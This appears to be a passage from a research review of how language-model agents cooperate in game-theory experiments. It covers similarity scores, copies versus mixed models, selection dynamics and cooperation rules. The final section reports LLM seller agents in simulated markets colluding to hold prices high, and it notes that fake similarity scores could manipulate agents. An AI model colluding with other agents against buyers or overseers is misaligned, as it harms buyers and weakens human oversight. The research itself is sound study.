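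The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. Kundu and colleagues had dropped an earlier version, "you are X% similar to your opponent", because the models interpreted it in incompatible ways. When they expressed the final version as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent different and Claude Haiku not at all. Calling the score a twist may also have led the models to infer that it ought to change their answer. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

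Adding a third player reduced cooperation far more than the theory predicts. The similarity threshold in the public goods game is still one-half, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time. Gemma contributed only at 100 per cent similarity, and Claude stopped contributing. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60 per cent similarity upwards. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50 per cent similarity, both partners will follow only a quarter of the time. But a player benefits even if only one partner follows, so the models may have underestimated the benefit of contributing.

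### Scores based on real tests, and on noise

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or a very hard exam. The choice of test made little difference. In two control conditions, the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the agents, which carry no information about how either one thinks. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this meaningless score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but at a score of 100 per cent DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues note that people make similar mistakes. An earlier study found that people help a stranger more if the two share a birthday.

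The researchers then measured the five models' actual similarity and had them play one another. Agreement was between 62 and 99 per cent on every test except the hard exam, where the models' answers differed much more. The average payoff in this game runs from 1, if everyone defects, to 2, if everyone cooperates. It was 1.73 when the similarity score came from moral dilemmas and 1.02 when it came from the exam. When each model instead judged its partner's similarity by reading the partner's exam answers and explanations, the scores were much higher and the average payoff was 1.62. The models were no more similar than before, so cooperation depended heavily on whether the researchers or the models themselves judged similarity.

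The best result in any condition was 1.80, which corresponds to a cooperation rate of 80 per cent. The result would be exactly the same if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini would then earn 3 points from each of the others, and they would earn nothing from it. Little matters in this game except whether a partner accepts the evidential argument, and agreement about moral dilemmas or personality questions is poor evidence of that.

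Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested the effects of a partner's identity and its reasoning separately, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Their cooperation depended on whether the partner would reach the same conclusion, whichever model it ran on. If this holds generally, two different models can cooperate for this reason as well as two copies can. Two copies may lack this reason to cooperate if their users have given them very different instructions.

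### Being told "you are playing yourself"

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave agents a name for their partner instead of a score. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round and could put some of them in a pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the two players shared it equally. In one condition, the prompt described the partner as another AI agent. In the other, it falsely gave the partner the model's own name. The instructions also told each agent to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or did neither. Each combination ran for 100 games.

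The table shows how the false name changed average contributions when both players had the same kind of instruction. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with reworded prompts, in which the agents no longer explained their choices or got a reminder of the rules every round.

| Model | Both collective | Both selfish | Both collective, reworded | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
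| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, the name lowered contributions among agents with collective instructions and raised them among agents with selfish ones. (At one point the paper's discussion describes a fall for the selfish pairs, but its figures show a rise for all four models.) The rise fits the evidential argument. A contributed point returns 0.8 to its owner, and another 0.8 if the partner contributes too, so contributing leaves an agent better off if the partner will follow more than a quarter of the time. The fall among collective agents doesn't fit, because a copy should be an even better partner for an agent that already wants to contribute.

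A simpler explanation for both changes is that the name made agents follow their instructions less closely. The layout of the prompts may have contributed, because the collective or selfish instruction came first in the unnamed version but after the sentence about the partner in the named version. The models may also not have taken the name as their own. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote that playing "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested it was facing another AI, and in one game it complained about a seventh reminder. Most of the effect disappeared with the reworded prompts. For Llama both changes reversed, and for Qwen the rise among selfish agents became a small fall. The experiment shows that a label can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence that agents favour their own copies.

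### Agents that have to work it out for themselves

In many real encounters, nobody will tell an agent what model its partner runs on. The agent might recognise its own style in the partner's messages, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether models can do this. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most were right less than 90 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy a model that wrote one text in ten could reach by always answering no.

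*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models mark their own messages in their internal activity. Editing this mark removed the models' ability to recognise their messages. It also changed the role they took in a game where they were not asked who had written what. However, the mark separates a model's own messages from everything else in a single conversation, and recognising a copy's messages in a separate conversation may be harder.

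Agents can also judge similarity from past moves. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where standard theory predicts mutual defection. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents see either a full history of their games with each other or a record of how both played against the same scripted opponents. The scripted version is particularly useful because it gives an agent evidence of similarity without a reason to repay past cooperation, whereas a history of joint play gives it both.

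*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) provides the theory behind this kind of cooperation. Its agents are uncertain about their own decision procedures and predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent considers cooperating, it learns something about itself, and therefore about any agent that deliberates in the same way. The theory distinguishes an equilibrium based on how similar the agents believe they are from one based on how similar they really are. The paper proves that agents settle into the first kind, provided that they gave the truth some probability at the start. Agents could therefore settle on cooperation, or fail to, because they misjudge how similar they are.

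### Matching and taking different roles

Some joint tasks require agents to do the same thing, and others require them to divide the work. In the river game described earlier, for example, at least one agent has to clean while the others pick apples. Similarity should make it easier for agents to act alike but harder for them to divide roles, because two copies that reason identically will choose the same role.

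Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 16 models and 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter. Two agents won a reward for giving the same answer in one condition, for giving different answers in another, and for neither in a third. The table shows how often two agents gave the same answer.

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
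|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The mixing effect M, measured by how often the pair succeeds, is −20 percentage points in the matching task and +19 in the differing task. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time even when they were supposed to differ.

The models could have avoided giving the same answer more often. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. Choosing differently might also matter outside the laboratory. In a numerical example, two companies' agents screen job applicants by reading either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different types of document, 73 per cent of the people hired are highly productive, compared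 with 69 per cent if both read the same type.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy improved results only slightly in both tasks. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 points in the differing task. Copies match well because they have the same habits, whether or not they are told they are copies.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told all 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves. They scored each one-shot game from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. When players had to choose different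 actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the good scores partly to knowledge of shared identity. But the models were always told about their partners, so the scores can't show how much this knowledge contributed. Scores were much lower in team games with four to six agents, which the two strongest models did not play. When there were three actions to choose from, most models did worse than the equilibrium baseline in nearly every type of game.

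### Mixed groups that know, or do not know, who is who

In a one-shot game where agents know nothing about their partners, mixing models doesn't change cooperation rates, except by chance, because a model can't treat copies of itself differently from other models. If agents can tell copies from other models, mixing can matter from the first move. Suppose copies learn that they are 100 per cent similar, and different models learn that they are 80 per cent similar. The answers that Kundu and colleagues collected predict these cooperation rates.

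| Pair | Average of the two same-model pairs | Mixed pair | M (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 85% | +35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The +35 comes from Claude Haiku's refusal to cooperate with an exact copy. It may not hold under a different prompt, since Haiku cooperated at high similarity scores once the prompt said the scores came from a test. The zero for GPT-5.4 mini does not reflect the bad outcome for Gemini, which earns 2 points with a copy of itself but nothing with GPT-5.4 mini. For Gemini and DeepSeek, M would fall to −100 if the stated similarity were 0 per cent instead of 80. Being able to tell a copy from a different model therefore harms cooperation between these two only if the stated similarity is low enough.

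A low similarity score can also prevent cooperation that would otherwise have happened. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. The models mostly chose the stag when told nothing about similarity, but did so less often when given low scores. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and crash if neither gives way. Gemma usually gave way, but never did so when told that the other driver was 0 per cent similar. The transcripts contain the argument that a completely different driver won't make the same choice, so it is safe to drive on, but two agents that both reason this way will crash.

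False similarity scores are a further danger because an agent that plans to defect benefits if its partner believes they are alike. With some models, even a score based on coin tosses can create that belief. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use made-up scores to manipulate deployed agents.

In larger groups, the composition matters even if every label is true. Take a public goods game with five players and a pot that grows by half, so that each contributed point returns 0.3 points to every player. Suppose that copies always act alike, and that different models follow each other with probability s. A player gains by contributing if

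0.3 × (1 + number of its copies + s × number of other players) ≥ 1

| Group | Lowest s at which model A contributes | Lowest s at which model B contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on model A, 1 on model B | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 on model A, 2 on model B | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Four copies of A have reason to contribute whatever the fifth player does, because each gets back 1.2 points from the copies' combined contributions for every point it puts in. The lone B player has no copies, so it needs much stronger evidence that the others will follow its choice. If s is 0.5, the A players contribute and the B player free-rides. With two B players and the same s, everyone has reason to contribute.

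## Selection and cooperation rules in mixed populations

Most experiments so far keep the mix of models in a group fixed. Outside the laboratory the mix will change, because people tend to switch to agents that earn them more. This selection can leave everyone poorer, including those who switch, but rules such as contracts can reverse its direction.

### How selection works between models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, applied selection to strategies that a single model had written. To study selection between models, researchers treat each model as one strategy. They have every model play every other model and a copy of itself, and put the average payoffs in a table. Then they imagine a large population with some share of each model, and use the table to work out what each model would earn there. The shares change according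 to the replicator equation:

change in xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of model i, fᵢ is what it earns on average in the current population, and f̄ is the average over the whole population. A model's share grows if it earns more than average. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the same equation to agents with different personas instead of different models.

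Suppose model A always cooperates and model B always defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. If x is A's share of the population, A earns 2x on average and B earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. B therefore earns 1 point more than A whatever the mix, and the population's average payoff is 1 + x. The table uses the update rule of Tewolde and colleagues, which multiplies each share by e^(0.1 × payoff) at every step and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

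| Step | A's share | A earns | B earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.54 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Each agent that switches from A to B gains 1 point, and its partner loses 2. By the end, even the agents that used B from the start score half as much as they did at first, because their high scores came from partners that used A.

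Suppose that the same two agents keep meeting, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and that A plays tit-for-tat. If each round counts in proportion to its chance of happening, two A agents average 2 points each per round and two B agents average 1. When A meets B, A averages 0.8 and B averages 1.4. A earns more than B when A makes up more than a quarter of the population. If the two start in equal numbers, A takes over and the population's average rises from 1.3 to 2. If A starts with a fifth of the population, B takes over and the average falls to 1.

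### Six models and four dilemmas

CoopEval, a benchmark published by Tewolde and colleagues in April 2026, tests whether rules of this kind work for real models. Its six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. Each is prompted to maximise its own points. Two of the four main games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the beginning of this report.

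- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower number minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but each gains by undercutting the other by one, and this reasoning leads all the way down to 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the other player gets 20.

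As mentioned earlier, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time when there were no extra rules.

As the previous section explained, mixing doesn't change cooperation rates when agents meet once and know nothing about each other. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't change average payoffs either, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. Mixing can lower cooperation or payoffs only when agents can react to each other, which all four rules in CoopEval allow.

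### What each rule asks of an agent

Under **repetition**, the same players keep meeting. Each sees what everyone did in the last three rounds and knows there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point now but can lose 1 point in every later round, and on average four more rounds follow.

**Reputation.** Partners change every round, and each agent sees its new partner's recent record. In some versions, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners. The agent has to decide for itself what to infer about its partner from the record and how its own move will look to future partners.

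**Mediators.** A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Each agent proposes a plan that states what the mediator will do for each possible number of delegators. The agents vote, and the plan with the most approvals takes effect. Each agent then delegates or plays for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan has the mediator cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The table shows what a player earns under this plan.

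| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates alone | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, so a player who understands the plan doesn't have to predict what its partner will do. Delegating could be worse if the plan cooperated even when only one player delegated.

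**Contracts.** A contract attaches a payment to each action. For example, it might make any defector pay the other player 2 points. The agents again propose and vote, and the winning contract applies only if every agent signs it.

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

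Tewolde and colleagues prove that purely selfish agents can sustain full cooperation under each of the four rules, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds. The agents may still not cooperate, because universal defection also remains stable under every rule.

### How much cooperation the rules produced

The table puts the published payoffs on a common scale, where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. Each model meets every model, including itself, equally often. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of selection.

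| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediators | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69 | 100 |
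| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Repetition did much worse in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. As in the larger groups described earlier, retaliation also harms players who have done nothing wrong. A larger group is also more likely to include a weak member. If each seat is filled at random from the six models, GPT-4o appears in 31 per cent of pairs and 42 per cent of groups of three. Contracts don't depend on retaliation, and they did best in the public goods game.

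The rules did not protect every model equally. With mediators, Claude averaged 2.08 points in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o averaged only 1.31. Claude's average is above the 2 points each player gets when both cooperate, so it must sometimes have earned 3 points when it, or the mediator acting for it, defected against a partner that cooperated.

With contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than each player gets if everyone cooperates fully. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, which could come from one very bad run and two ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it does show that a signed contract can move points from one model to another as well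 as make both better off.

### Changing partners and mixing models

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the cooperation that comes from repeated play "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". They mean that individual partners change, whether or not those partners run on different models. For example, Claude and GPT-5.2 can play each other for fifteen rounds, while two copies of Claude can meet only once.

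The average fell from 59 under repetition to 32 or 23 under reputation. The same six models took part in both conditions, so the presence of different models alone can't explain the fall. When partners change, an agent can no longer respond to a defection by defecting against the same player in the next round. It also has to read a more complicated history.

Separating the two causes would take four conditions.

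| | Same partner throughout | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | tested | not tested |
| Different models | tested | tested |

The missing condition is the single-model reputation group mentioned earlier. If copies of one model did as badly as the mixed group, changing partners would explain the whole problem. If they did much better, mixing models would be making the problem worse.

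### Why selection helped

Without any rules, selection lowered the average from 7 to 2, mainly by removing GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated with any regularity. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection raised the average to almost 100. The calculation gave more weight to models that did well with one another. The payoff table stayed the same, and no model learned anything.

The repeated public goods game shows which models selection removes. The population that remained after selection earned an average of 1.497 points out of a possible 1.5. Claude and both versions of Gemini earned at least 1.49 there. GPT-5.2 would have earned only 1.29, less than GPT-4o, a much older model. According to Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defect in the first round of this game, even when they know they will meet the same players again.

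A model's early earnings can also be a poor guide to its later earnings. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B was the second-best earner when all models were equally common but the second-worst by the end, probably because the models it had been profiting from became rare.

All of these calculations start with equal shares. In the tit-for-tat example, a population with too few reciprocators moves towards defection under the same rule, so the result might not hold in a market where most agents defect at first. The result also depends on agents being able to identify each other or make agreements. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, players saw only how many others had cooperated, and selection in groups of 64 favoured selfish instructions.

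### Models that contribute out of habit

Rules like these assume that agents respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh and colleagues tested this with the collective-risk game described earlier, in which six players with 40 units each must contribute 120 in total. They varied the probability p that everyone loses their savings if the group falls short. A player who contributes the fair share of 20 keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best on average by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 when p is above 0.5.

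Four of the five models contributed at every risk level, including zero risk, where contributing loses money and helps nobody. The table shows the average contribution at zero risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
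| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The difference in prompts, shown in the last column, may explain why the models look much more selfish in CoopEval. CoopEval tells agents to maximise their own points, whereas the original prompt here gives them no individual goal and says that the group "must" reach its target. The two studies also use different models and games, so the prompt may not be the only reason.

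Most of the models changed their contributions little with the size of the risk, even when told that only their own payoff mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from 8 units at 10 per cent risk to 20 at 90 per cent, but Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 at both levels. Strong caution might explain that pattern, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk. With the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and Luna all contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk, although they could mostly identify the option with the higher average payoff when asked separately.

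Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did this. Because a player needs a few rounds to learn how its partners behave, contributions made after success had become impossible are more informative. Qwen still contributed 12 more units at that stage and Grok 11, while the other three models stopped almost completely. The models played 186 of the 1,000 scripted games perfectly, and in each of these the best response happened to be the fair share.

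### Who profits from whom

All members of a group face the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less ends up with more on average, unless the group misses the target and is certain to lose everything. Models that habitually contribute more therefore subsidise the others in a mixed group. This explains Grok's low earnings in mixed groups. The largest gap was with Luna, which earned 14.5 units more per player than Grok.

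Qwen and Luna both profit from generous partners. Qwen contributes nothing in the last round 93 per cent of the time, whether or not the group needs its money. Luna seems to take advantage of its partners' generosity, since it holds back 53 per cent of the time when the others' fair shares would be enough, but only 2 per cent of the time when its own contribution is needed. Both habits are hard to recognize as exploitation in a single-model group, because no other model bears the loss.

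At 90 per cent risk, groups that combined Gemini and Qwen earned the following amounts per player.

| Qwen players, out of six | Each Gemini player earns | Each Qwen player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | | 2.2 |

With one Qwen player, the average is 9.2 units, compared with a weighted average of 17.0 for the two single-model groups, so M is −7.8. Gemini loses more than half of its earnings, while Qwen earns over four times as much as in an all-Qwen group.

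Whether selection favours Qwen depends on which players' payoffs are compared. If the six players in a group compare payoffs only with each other, Qwen does slightly better than Gemini, with 9.5 units against 9.2, so the others have a reason to copy it. This comparison doesn't show them that everyone would have earned 20 units without Qwen in the group.

Now suppose 30 agents, only one of which runs on Qwen, form groups of six at random. A Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with the Qwen agent, and earns about 18.1 units on average. The Qwen agent still earns 9.5, so agents that compare earnings beyond their own group will copy Gemini.

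Huynh and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated selection among all five models. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen had the largest long-run share at every risk level they tested. At 90 per cent risk, the selected models reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30, Gemini took over completely at 50 and 90 per cent risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. At 10 per cent risk, Qwen won at both population sizes because the expected loss from missing the target is small.

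The winner also depends on which models are available. Without Gemini, Luna would take over the larger population at 50 and 90 per cent risk. Ranking agents by their earnings within each group can reward the agent that ruins the group.

### Can rules remove the mixing penalty?

The CoopEval averages limit how large the penalty can be. With six equally common models, one pairing in six is self-play. If Y is the average payoff over all pairings and S is the average in self-play, the average mixing effect is

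M = 1.2 × (Y − S)

In the prisoner's dilemma, S can't be more than 2, the payoff for full cooperation. The average penalty is therefore at most 0.28 points with repetition, 0.20 with mediators and 0.19 with contracts. For comparison, full cooperation is worth 1 point more than mutual defection. The true penalties may be smaller, since some models also fail to cooperate fully with their own copies.

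For the newer models, mediators seem to eliminate the penalty in this game. In the population that remained after selection, Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini each earned between 1.99 and 2.00 points. Even if only one model had survived, the other three would have earned these scores by playing with a different model.

Success depends on how much the agents have to work out for themselves. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the rules differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and how to respond. Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent only has to compare two payoffs, whereas with a mediator it has to recognise that delegating is safe. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Qwen3-30B also did not consistently delegate.

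Reputation is the most demanding rule, and agents expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their decisions under it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more when they saw two past rounds than when they saw three. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter future makes a good reputation less valuable. Tewolde notes that the experiment gave agents no way to agree on how to judge a record, so a reputation system with an explicit standard might do better. Similarity scores, discussed in the previous section, also work only if agents reason about them in compatible ways.

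Writing a good contract is harder than following one. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts no more than two-thirds of the time. Contracts also did worse than the other rules in the stag hunt from the previous section. Average payoffs there were 3.7 out of 5 without any rule, 4.3 with contracts and about 4.9 or more with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from contracts in this game, perhaps because the payments complicated a simple choice.

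A rule that changes payoffs may also fail with agents that contribute out of habit. Restricting their actions may work better, for example by having every player commit to all ten contributions at the start. Huynh and colleagues calculate that, of the 323 mixed groups with a Qwen player that missed the target, 298 would have reached it if each of Qwen's zero contributions in the last round had been 2 units instead. This assumes that the other players would have behaved the same way, and the researchers did not test a rule that restricts actions. Such a rule would not require Qwen to understand why the last round matters.

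## When cooperation is collusion: mixed-model sellers in simulated markets

In the social dilemmas described so far, cooperation harmed nobody outside the group. Sellers face a similar dilemma, but their cooperation harms buyers. Each seller earns more if all of them keep prices high than if all of them compete, and even more if it undercuts the others while their prices stay high. If mixing models makes cooperation harder, markets whose sellers use different models should have lower prices, and the mixing penalty would benefit buyers. Simulated markets are therefore the closest direct test of the claim that diverse AI systems collude less, though collusion against human oversight may work differently.

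Several of these experiments use a market in which each unit costs its seller $1 and buyers prefer cheaper products but don't all switch to the cheapest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers. The competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is $1.33. The monopoly price, which gives the sellers the highest joint profit, is $2.05. Each seller earns 0.20 a round if all four charge $2.05, and 0.08 if all four charge $1.33. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 0.34, and each of the others earns 0.08.

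### When two sellers can keep prices high

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a simple model with two sellers. Both charge a high price until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price for ever. Let C be a seller's profit per round while both keep the price high, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit under competition. A seller with patience δ values a dollar earned next round at δ dollars now. Keeping the price high pays if

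C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, D is 3, C is 2 and N is 1, so both sellers need a δ of at least one-half. If a rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ, the threshold rises to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

For the same payoffs, this is two-thirds when the rival notices half the time. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough.

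In Keppo and colleagues' model, a difference in patience doesn't by itself make collusion harder, although they conclude that differences in patience or data do. Only the patience (δ) of the less patient seller matters. Sellers with a δ of 0.6 and 0.9 can collude, while two identical sellers with a δ of 0.3 can't.

The experiments are consistent with this. Keppo and colleagues had two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per condition. The agents saw their own past prices, sales and profits, and usually their rival's prices, but not the formula for demand. The prompt made an agent patient (δ = 0.95) or impatient (δ = 0). The researchers then repeated these conditions with GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. The table shows how far final prices stood above the competitive level.

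| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Both impatient | 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |

For DeepSeek, the average of the two matched pairs is 11 per cent, so M, the mixing effect of unequal patience, is about −1 percentage point. For GPT-5-mini, the average is 14 per cent and M is +22 points. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one lowered prices, but replacing both would have lowered them further.

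The effect of unequal data is harder to judge, because Keppo and colleagues ran no pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran such pairs in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using copies of one model. Hiding rivals' prices from both sellers roughly halved the rise above the competitive price. The low price in the unequal pair may therefore have little to do with inequality, since identical sellers also charge less when they lack this information.

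Unequal information doesn't always bring prices down to the competitive level either. In another market, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that saw only a summary of its own results. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales to charge slightly less. Prices averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, about twice the competitive level, and the less informed agent took 71 per cent of the profit. This was a single run, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

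### More sellers, other algorithms and smaller models

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They report that prices rose 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. However, they measure every market against $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so these percentages understate the rises with three or more sellers. The table uses each market's own competitive price, calculated from the same demand formula.

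| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size. Four sellers took much longer than two to settle on a price, but ended just as far above the competitive level. Five sellers did not settle on a price within 1,000 rounds, but buyers still paid about 15 per cent more than the competitive price.

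The clearest evidence of a real mixing penalty comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each pair of previous prices. Keppo and colleagues trained these programs against each other and then paired them with patient DeepSeek agents. Prices never settled, and they ended 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above when it was still learning.

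Calvano and colleagues had earlier found that Q-learning programs can also keep prices high among themselves. Even if a pair of them charged only the competitive price, the average of the two matched pairs would be 11 per cent, so M would be −9 or −3 points. The smaller figure could be an artefact, because Keppo and colleagues counted only the lowest price in the final round for markets that never settled. Like the Hanabi programs described earlier, these programs had trained only with each other, so they may not have responded to a language model's steady high price.

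Differences in model size did not have this effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large models. The mixed pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large models. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held its price near $1.82 while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. This resembles the lake experiments, where a stronger model may have led a weaker one to a sustainable catch, but here buyers pay higher prices as a result.

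Once the smaller model had settled at about $1.80, the larger one stopped acting as a generous leader, cut its price to $1.75 and took more of the sales. Keppo and colleagues suggest that unequal ability can stabilise collusion by giving each seller a role. That is plausible, but the account of the roles rests mainly on one run, and they didn't test two small models together, so M is unknown.

None of these conditions mixed models from different developers. Both DeepSeek models come from the same family, and the GPT-5-mini agents interacted only with copies of themselves.

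### Sellers using models from four developers

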